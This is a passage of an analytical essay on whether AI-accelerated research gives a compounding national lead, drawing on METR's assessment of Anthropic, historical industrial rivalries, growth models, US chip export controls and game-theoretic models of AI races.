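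The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anything this dramatic will happen. Rendall and colleagues name his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) as possibly one of the two strongest cases against an intelligence explosion. He argues that supporters of the hypothesis have offered too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. Good ideas become harder to find, and by the 2010s it took more than 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall if even one essential step fails to speed up, and hardware eventually reaches physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

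In the equation, *β* already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, which prevents an explosion only if AI labour grows too slowly to make up for it. The chip industry kept up steady progress by adding researchers, and a company can add copies of a model much faster than it can hire people. The argument from chess depends on the choice of scale, as Ord's discussion of ratings shows. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Forethought's workarounds extrapolate from past gains in efficiency, and a chip factory takes a long time to build however good the software is. Thorstad has a good case against an explosion that continues for many orders of magnitude, but a weaker one against a few years of very fast progress, which could be enough to upset a balance of power. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre,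 found that specialists disagreed about how likely such scenarios were, but it warned of "major strategic surprise".

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys and data on training compute, headcount and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

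Anthropic has been improving its models an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate is based on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so performance on messier tasks may not have improved as much.

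Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on public models alone could be explained by one big jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with no change in the underlying pace. The data on unreleased internal models do not fit that explanation.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. It thinks other causes contributed more in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Todd had earlier considered more ordinary explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, including a one-time increase in compute and Anthropic catching up with its rivals. METR's finding makes the compute explanation much less likely.

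Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it, along with the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The investigators did see it, so their conclusion is worth more than a company's own statement. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks rivals could copy part of what makes its research faster.

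Doubling overall progress probably took far more than twice the research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimates that it took about ten times as much. Part of the progress comes from using more chips, which AI assistance has not sped up, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Her estimate is above that range because the easy discoveries also run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but METR had warned in May that answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

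Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers further, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her calculation can also support a more cautious view, because if ten times the labour only doubles the pace, then experiments and chips are already limiting progress, and another tenfold increase would speed up the discovery of methods only about threefold. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

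### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company meets if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In a stock-market filing amended on 2 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", and that it had not relied on observations of current models.

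The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and the filing does not say how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when. Zinner points out that benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act too late. In August Anthropic had told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner reports, however, that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the August report called it plausible that the factor was above two, and that its figures implied 1.97 on one indicator.

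Anthropic also acts on the belief that the loop gives an advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to "close the loop", and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

### Faster for everyone, or faster for the leader

METR examined only Anthropic, so the evidence about other developers is indirect. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead. At those rates, it would gain on a typical competitor each year by about six months of progress at the old pace. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores unreliable. Anthropic's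 small lead in the public rankings does not suggest that it is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, at least in released models.

Chinese researchers are also working on AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025 a team in Shanghai described ASI-Arch, a system that ran 1,773 experiments on its own and found 106 new designs for one component of language models. The experiments used small models, and the results don't show how much faster they made a Chinese company's research. Changes in the performance gap are more informative. Anthropic's acceleration began in about October 2025, but open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, fell no further behind in index points before July 2026.

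For most of its first year, the acceleration looks like faster progress for everyone, with enough copying to keep the ratio roughly steady. The weaker Chinese results since October are too recent to show whether the ratio is now growing, and METR's figures don't settle the question either. An exponent above 1 would make the growth rate rise with capability, but a one-time improvement, such as the arrival of coding agents good enough to use all day, would also double the pace.

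The ratio could grow even if the exponent is 1 or lower, because AI researchers run on chips. In Ord's version of the model, the constant *k* contains the term *C*^*λ*. If the leader has nine times as many chips and *λ* is ½, its *k* is three times as large. With an exponent of 1, the leader would then grow three times as fast as a follower that copied nothing. With an exponent of ½, the ratio would settle at 9 instead of shrinking towards 1. Automating research makes the American advantage in chips more valuable than it was when people did the work, unless Chinese companies can copy quickly enough to make up for it. Todd adds that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips.

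## From an AI lead to national economic growth

An AI lead might also compound through the economy. If AI makes a country more productive, the country can afford more chips, more researchers and stronger armed forces. Britain's industrial lead in the nineteenth century might have sustained itself in a similar way, but the United States had overtaken Britain by 1900, and Germany had done so by 1913.

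### How Britain lost its lead

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing. kwharbaugh (2005), in *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, reproduces the figures from Paul Kennedy's 1987 history of that name:

| | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| Germany | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| United States | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |

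British industry kept growing, but German and American industry grew faster. On Bairoch's index of total industrial potential, Britain rose from 73 in 1880 to 127 in 1913, while Germany rose from 27 to 138 and the United States from 47 to 298. The ratio of British to German industry fell from 2.7 to slightly below 1. Britain's lead over Germany in coal production, which does not depend on Bairoch's methods, also shrank. Figures in the Modern History Sourcebook imply that Britain mined about four times as much coal as Germany in the early 1860s and one and a half times as much in 1900–04.

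Part of the explanation is that followers had more room to improve. In *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification*, Crafts (2020) finds that German output per person rose from 56% of the British level in 1871 to 74% in 1913. Germany still had many people on unproductive farms, and their move into other work added about 0.36 percentage points a year to its productivity growth. Britain had largely completed this change and gained only 0.06 points a year from it.

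Britain also invested much of the wealth from its lead abroad rather than in extending that lead. Between 1873 and 1913 it invested 8.0% of its output at home and 4.7% abroad, while Germany invested 12.8% at home and 2.0% abroad. *Slouching Towards Utopia?*, a history of the twentieth-century economy, argues that without enough investment in new machines, British workers and firms never learned the skills needed to develop advanced technology. Crafts replies that foreign assets paid well and spread risk, so investors would have gained nothing by bringing the money home. Both can be right, because an investment can be good for its owner but do little for the country's industrial strength.

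Crafts thinks Britain's real weakness was research and training. In 1910 its universities had 3,000 science and technology students, compared with 25,000 at Germany's. Britain's share of the patents that the United States granted to foreigners fell from 35% in 1883 to 23% in 1913, while Germany's rose from 19% to 34%.

The American case looks more like a compounding lead. A huge home market and cheap energy made mass production profitable, and American firms then developed more methods suited to large factories. Many of these methods would have been unprofitable in Britain. But the American share of world manufacturing also fell eventually, from about half in 1945 to 31.5% in 1980. American factories made slightly more cars in 1980 than in 1960, yet their share of world car production fell from 52% to 23% because other countries had built their own car industries.

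Losing its lead cost Britain little money. Crafts cites an estimate that German industrialisation reduced British national income in 1913 by no more than 0.2%. The danger was military, because Germany produced enough steel to build a fleet that worried British ministers.

### Inventing a technology or adopting it widely

Germany's strength in chemistry and patents did not make its whole economy the most productive. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding builds on cases like this to argue that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals do. Such a technology, like electricity, keeps improving, has many uses and makes other technologies more valuable. Many scholars believe instead that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting near-monopoly profits.

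In Ding's account, this takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Britain trained them in the first industrial revolution through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the late nineteenth century, the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, while Germany led in chemicals. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to become the leading economy. But American businesses made wider use of computers, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

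In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has already spread. Ding replies that researchers can get an early indication by counting the different fields whose patents refer to it. The objection is weaker for AI, whose uses already range from programming to chemistry.

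Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding infers which training systems work from the countries that succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not specify the right institutions in advance and says their form has changed from one revolution to the next. His theory therefore explains the past better than it predicts whether China or the United States will adopt AI more widely.

David Kang thinks Japan fell short mainly because it had too few people. China has four times the American population, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that a large population also has to be fed and policed, and that a better measure of power combines a country's total output with its output per person. The usual method is to multiply the two. China's output is about 65% of America's at market exchange rates, so its score would be roughly a tenth of the American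 one. Japan's relative score in the early 1990s was several times higher. China's score seems too low for a country with its armed forces, so Kang is probably right that size matters more for military power than Ding allows.

Crafts's evidence suggests another difficulty. If American factories adopted mass production because they had a huge market and cheap energy, wide adoption resulted partly from advantages the country already had, and better training in Britain would not have closed the gap.

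Ding expects a general-purpose technology to take decades to raise productivity across an economy. Chinese models have typically trailed American ones by seven months, which would hardly matter on that timescale, and Ding criticises American policymakers for worrying more about leaks to China than about training engineers. But Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and could help spread itself. If AI systems can do the engineering needed to install AI in a hospital or a factory, a shortage of engineers will delay adoption much less than it did with electricity.

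### How growth models produce large gains

Some economic models predict much faster change than anything in Ding's history. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites a model by Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years. That is growth of about 26% a year, compared with 1.5% a year for German output per person when Germany was catching up with Britain.

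The forecast holds only if AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive work) needs a training run no more than 2,500 times larger than any so far. The largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or more than ten-billion-fold in total. At that pace, they would reach this size in about five years. If AGI needs far more computation, or something other than computation, it would arrive later than forecast.

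The other important assumption concerns what happens to the work that AI cannot do. Economists often represent this with a formula like

*Y* = (½*X*^*ρ* + ½*H*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *Y* is output, *X* is work that AI speeds up and *H* is work that still depends on people. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*XH*). The table shows how much output rises when *X* increases and *H* stays the same:

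| Increase in *X* | *σ* = 0.25 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.24 times | 1.67 times | 1.79 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.26 times | 10 times | 30 times |

At 0.25, a hundredfold increase in what AI does raises output by only a quarter, because the work people still do limits output. Growth models escape this limit by having AI take over that work too. In Epoch AI's model, large gains arrive before AI can do every task, so the result depends heavily on how easily the economy can work around the tasks AI can't yet do.

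### More code, but few more programs

Economists have estimated this elasticity for software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on when they used AI. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar ones who had not, and compared the two groups' activity before and after the adoption.

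Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of code changes by 40%. The cumulative increase rose to 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and to 180% with agents that work on their own. The gain shrank at each later stage of production. MIT Sloan reports that the extra coding led to 50% more projects but only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility for releasing it. With that elasticity and half the weight on coding, the formula above predicts that 180% more coding would raise output by 24%, close to the 30% they found. In the four large app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps had risen moderately, but total app use had not. Even if AI took over testing and release, software companies might not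 find enough customers for the extra software.

These estimates describe firms that have added AI to their existing ways of working. Early factory owners similarly replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor, and gained much more once they redesigned the factory. Programmers may be at a similar stage. The elasticity may also soon be out of date, because the three generations of tools arrived within a few years and the newest agents can test and review code as well as write it.

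The gains from AI tools also depend on who uses them. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research finding that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. All of the gain went to experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for more of their code. This supports Ding's emphasis on skills, at least for the tools of that time.

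A gain in software alone would not transform a national economy. If software made up 3% of a country's output and AI raised it by 30%, national output would rise by less than 1%, plus any gains other industries made from having more software. Further growth would require other industries to adopt AI. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already used AI, almost a quarter said they made at least moderate use of AI agents, but only a fifth had mature rules for controlling them.

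Ding judges the United States better placed to spread AI than China, which lags in training software engineers and in businesses' use of information technology. But he also attributes 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007 to higher productivity, which Kang takes as a sign that China can absorb new technology well. Neither country has yet turned AI into a decisive economic advantage. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million AI chips, enough to generate several times the text of all the world's books in a day. They said nobody had found a way to use output on that scale to change the foundations of a nation's power.

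Early adoption can also bring losses. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organisation RAND, argues that countries will compete on the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains 10 units a year from AI but loses 4 to such problems, and a second country starts two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 2. The second country catches up in total net benefits eight years after the first country started, and is ahead from then on. How realistic this is depends on whether followers can learn from the leader's accidents and so have fewer of their own.

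### Who pays for the chips

For an AI industry to finance its own expansion, its chips have to earn more than they lose in value. If chips lose 20% of their value each year and earn 30% after running costs, an owner who reinvests everything can increase its stock by 10% a year. Doubling the stock every year would require earnings of 120%. If the industry grows faster than its earnings allow, the extra money has to come from investors, lenders or the profits of other businesses.

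OpenAI is still far from profitable. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months before, though the company says it is growing rapidly.

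Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That sum would cover losses the size of OpenAI's for almost two years. Spending on data centres is larger. Pruet and colleagues estimate that private AI investment in the United States was more than $100 billion in 2024, and say the largest cloud companies spent several times that amount on AI computing in 2025. Those companies can draw on profits from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services.

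Outside capital and the profits of older businesses are thus paying for most of the growth in compute, while revenue from AI covers a rising share of the cost. The loop between AI and wealth does not yet sustain itself and depends partly on the expectation that it will, which can change quickly. On 5 November the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors were worried about financing and whether the spending would bring adequate returns.

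Investors still bought Anthropic's shares two weeks after the November fall, and by 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price. Investors who expect a leader to stay ahead give it the money to do so, which can turn a small technical lead into a larger one. A long slump would have the opposite effect, and would probably hurt American developers most because they have more outside capital to lose. Like British investors before 1914, owners of AI companies will build abroad if they expect better returns there, unless their government stops them.

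### From wealth to military strength

A government can convert wealth into military strength very quickly in an emergency. According to Kennedy's figures, American war production rose from 2% of national output in 1939 to 40% in 1943, while civilian production also grew. But this took a world war. In 1913, the United States had more than twice Germany's industrial potential but a far smaller army.

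Adopting a military innovation also takes more than money. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether a state adopts an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far the armed forces must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required extensive reorganisation. Britain pioneered them, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had gone further in building their fleets around them. When an innovation costs little but requires major reorganisation, a rich state's wealth gives it little advantage, and its established services may resist giving up the roles and equipment they value.

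Military AI may often be of this second kind. Once a company has trained a model, a copy costs almost nothing, but an army that uses it has to change how it plans, who makes decisions and how it trains its officers. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared forces that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another expert thought officials had enough information about AI but did not believe it deeply enough to act.

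Procurement adds further delay. Governments order ships and aircraft that they expect to use for decades, assuming that science will advance at its usual pace. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and navies would be receiving new submarines designed around outdated assumptions about sensors. A leader with a large, expensive fleet could have more to replace than a follower that had waited to build one.

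Private companies also own most of the computing power. In 2025 the Pentagon spent about $140 billion on research, development and testing, while the private sector spent more than that on AI infrastructure. The government benefits from technology it did not pay to develop, but it may not be able to use the chips when it needs them. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a country would take to put its computing power to national use after deciding to do so. A state with fewer chips but closer links between its companies and armed forces might have more chips available in the first weeks of a crisis.

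Military spending can also slow the economic growth that pays for it. Kennedy thought that heavy defence budgets and low investment in civilian research had helped to erode America's economic lead after 1945, much as they had held back Soviet industry. AI could make this trade-off less severe, because factories, laboratories and armies can use the same models and chips. But they cannot all do so at once, and a government that took over data centres for defence would reduce the revenue that its AI companies need to buy the next generation of chips.

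## Whether governments race harder because they expect AI gains to compound

If governments believe that AI gains compound, Van Evera's hypothesis predicts that they will seek a widening lead, deny their rivals what they need to catch up, and accept greater sacrifices and more danger to do so. Officials' statements are weak evidence of such beliefs, because politicians call almost any competition a race. Policies that require some sacrifice are better evidence, and the American controls on chip exports are the most useful test because they deprive American companies of sales.

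### American aims

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones, such as advanced chips. He treated computing as a cumulative resource, calling it a force multiplier because progress in it would help many other fields.

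Later statements went further. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which said "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Rendall and colleagues report that by September 2026 President Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

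### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A year later it adjusted the technical limits and extended the requirement to certain foreign companies wherever they operated, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

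Policy towards China then loosened. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit American export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. The reversal came in the same month as the Action Plan. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

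The formal rule followed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives maintaining American technological superiority as a reason for the change. It lets officials approve sales of the H200 and similar chips case by case, provided that total shipments of a chip to China do not exceed half of those to American customers. American customers therefore get at least twice as many of each covered chip, and American companies can also buy newer ones. But Nvidia produces far more computing power than Huawei, so large sales under the cap could still have greatly reduced the American lead in compute. The rule was closer to staying a generation or two ahead, the approach Sullivan had rejected, than to seeking the largest possible lead.

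The US tightened its export controls again in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Fewer than 600 of the strongest chips covered by the January rule would be enough to exceed this amount, and linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared diversion to China. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence or stop serving Chinese customers.

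Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

These changes fit the theory only loosely. Morrison Foerster see a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, but a government convinced that computing power compounds would hardly have spent most of a year reopening sales. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the disagreement was partly over how to keep a lead. The timing of the November rule probably owes more to politics than to new evidence about compounding. Congress was investigating chip smuggling and lax enforcement, and a scandal at Nvidia had increased the pressure, as *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) describes. The rule also formally abolished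 the controls on model weights, which a government determined to stop every leak might have kept.

### What Chinese leaders want from AI

In public, China's leaders have mostly emphasized self-reliance and the wide use of AI. China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in 2024 added a third round worth 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for a national effort to master advanced chips and basic software. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers industry, public services, government and scientific research, and aims for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This is closer to Jeffrey Ding's advice to spread a technology through the economy than to a sprint to build the most powerful model.

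Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no public statements by the government about getting there first. Some Chinese companies are more explicit, including Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. But Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, and the government would have good reason to stop them if it expected the first state to reach superintelligence to dominate all others.

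This evidence has two weaknesses. A state that is behind has reason to hide its ambitions, as Stalin did when he belittled the atomic bomb while building one as fast as he could. China's modest spending on computing power is also hard to interpret, because the export controls limit what it can buy, and its spending might look much the same even if the government wanted a crash programme.

### Slower progress and more substitution

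The controls have probably slowed China by leaving its companies with far less computing power, but the effect on their models was hard to see until the autumn of 2026, partly because many chips got through. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips, many times the number at Huawei's site in Horinger. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, which suggests how much Chinese companies depended on renting chips abroad. The controls have therefore never had the full effect their text implies, and their record may understate what strict enforcement would do.

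The export controls have also encouraged Chinese developers to switch to domestic chips. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may be helping Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers in a way that subsidies never could. He writes for investors, and the $70 billion is a market forecast, not a measure of what these companies can make. But his reasoning is sound, because Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips and software, and Huawei could not easily win them over while they could still buy from Nvidia.

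China set up its chip fund before the export controls began, so it would have replaced some foreign chips with domestic ones anyway. The government has also pushed for this directly, and when the H20 became legal to sell again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. The controls strengthened the case for substitution, much as the 1941 asset freeze confirmed what Japan's total-war officers had said about relying on foreign oil.

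A company that cannot buy chips has less computing power immediately, while developing domestic replacements takes years, and longer under American limits on chipmaking equipment. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, the initial shortage may matter more than the eventual replacements. If it arrives much later, the United States may have given up sales and influence while helping to create a chip industry that it can no longer cut off.

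### How the prize affects caution

Formal models show why the belief in a compounding lead matters. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, consider two states that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by spending less effort on safety. One of them gets AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful state still wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which represents accidents, misuse and war. A state gains by accelerating against a careful rival if

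(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the increase in its chance of winning times the difference between winning and losing. Suppose the total prize is 100, *x* is 20% and *c* is 20. The table compares a prize that goes entirely to the winner with one that the two states share 60 to 40. The first number in each pair is what state 1 can expect.

| State 1 | State 2 | Winner takes all | Shared 60 to 40 |
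|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Accelerates | Careful | 60, 0 | 36, 24 |
| Careful | Accelerates | 0, 60 | 24, 36 |
| Both accelerate | | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

When the winner takes everything, each state does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both end up with 30, although each would have had 50 if both had been careful. When they share the prize, accelerating against a careful rival lowers a state's payoff from 50 to 36, so neither has reason to break an agreement to be careful. With these numbers, the temptation to break it disappears once the loser gets more than about 17 of the 100.

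Even with sharing, a state that expects its rival to accelerate still prefers 30 to 24, so both may race simply because each expects the other to. A false belief that a rival is racing can thus start a race, and Rendall and colleagues fear this will happen if China comes to believe the American talk.

In a longer version of the model, the pressure to accelerate grows as AGI gets closer. Each state chooses a pace and keeps to it. Every round there is some chance that one of them reaches AGI, and until then they earn ordinary returns from AI. With the winner-take-all prize from earlier, accelerating alone is worth 10 more than mutual caution. For careful development to remain the better choice, it has to earn about 1.1 more per round than accelerating if the chance of AGI is 10% a round, and 10 more if the chance is 50%. Two states might therefore go slowly for years and then start racing when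 they think AGI is near.

Whether the prize in AI is winner-take-all depends on how strongly AI gains compound and how fast they spread. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026) calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post", but also finds that open models repeatedly close the gap with the frontier within months. If the loser can have nearly the same technology that soon, the prize looks more like a shared one, unless the winner can do something irreversible in the meantime.

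### When the size of the danger stops mattering

In the RAND model, a large enough danger restrains both states. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this stops being true once a race is under way. A state that deploys AGI pays a cost *I* and, with probability *π*, gets a safe system worth *V*, of which its rival receives a share *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them *D*. The leader can expect

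(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the follower

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 80%, each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets none of the prize. A state prefers leading to following if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it can expect to gain from deployment only if the prize is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 40, so each state would rather lead even though deployment leaves both worse off. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe widens the region, because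 it raises the upper limit to 112.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5.

Tan's result depends on assuming that at least one state will deploy. If neither did in this example, each would get zero, which is better than losing 10, so a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Tan acknowledges that the model treats the rival's acceleration as given, whereas the RAND model covers the choice made before a race begins. Even so, in both papers danger restrains a state only if it believes its rival will match its restraint.

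A state's confidence in its own safety methods makes it more eager to race. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, going first appears to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 20. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing. The states that fear AI most may therefore be among the most eager to build it, if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

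Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 44% of it before competition stopped causing deployment earlier than was best for the two states together. Inspections would help while both were far from AGI, but a state that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. In the simplest game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes them more competitive, but adding risks that threaten both can make cooperation possible.

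Both the RAND model and Tan's leave out the possibility that two reckless developers are more dangerous than one. In the winner-take-all column, if the danger lowered each state's payoff by 20 when one accelerates but by 60 when both do, mutual acceleration would give each −10, while a state that stayed careful against an accelerating rival would get zero. Its best response to a racing rival would then be to hold back. This could be realistic if developers skip safety tests because they have a close competitor, but not if a single badly designed system would be enough to cause disaster.

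### Commerce and talk of a race

Much of the acceleration would happen without any government involvement. According to International Energy Agency figures cited by ABC News, capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and is expected to rise another 75% in 2026, which would bring it to about $700 billion. These companies want customers and fear one another, and most of them would be building data centres even if China had no AI industry. Spending on AI is therefore poor evidence for a theory about how states behave.

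Companies also benefit when politicians believe in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against some rules on copyrighted material because they would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August 2026 for measures to speed up American innovation and slow rivals. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Van Evera made a similar point about armed services and their budgets. Nvidia has the opposite interest on exports, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also speaks of helping America to lead.

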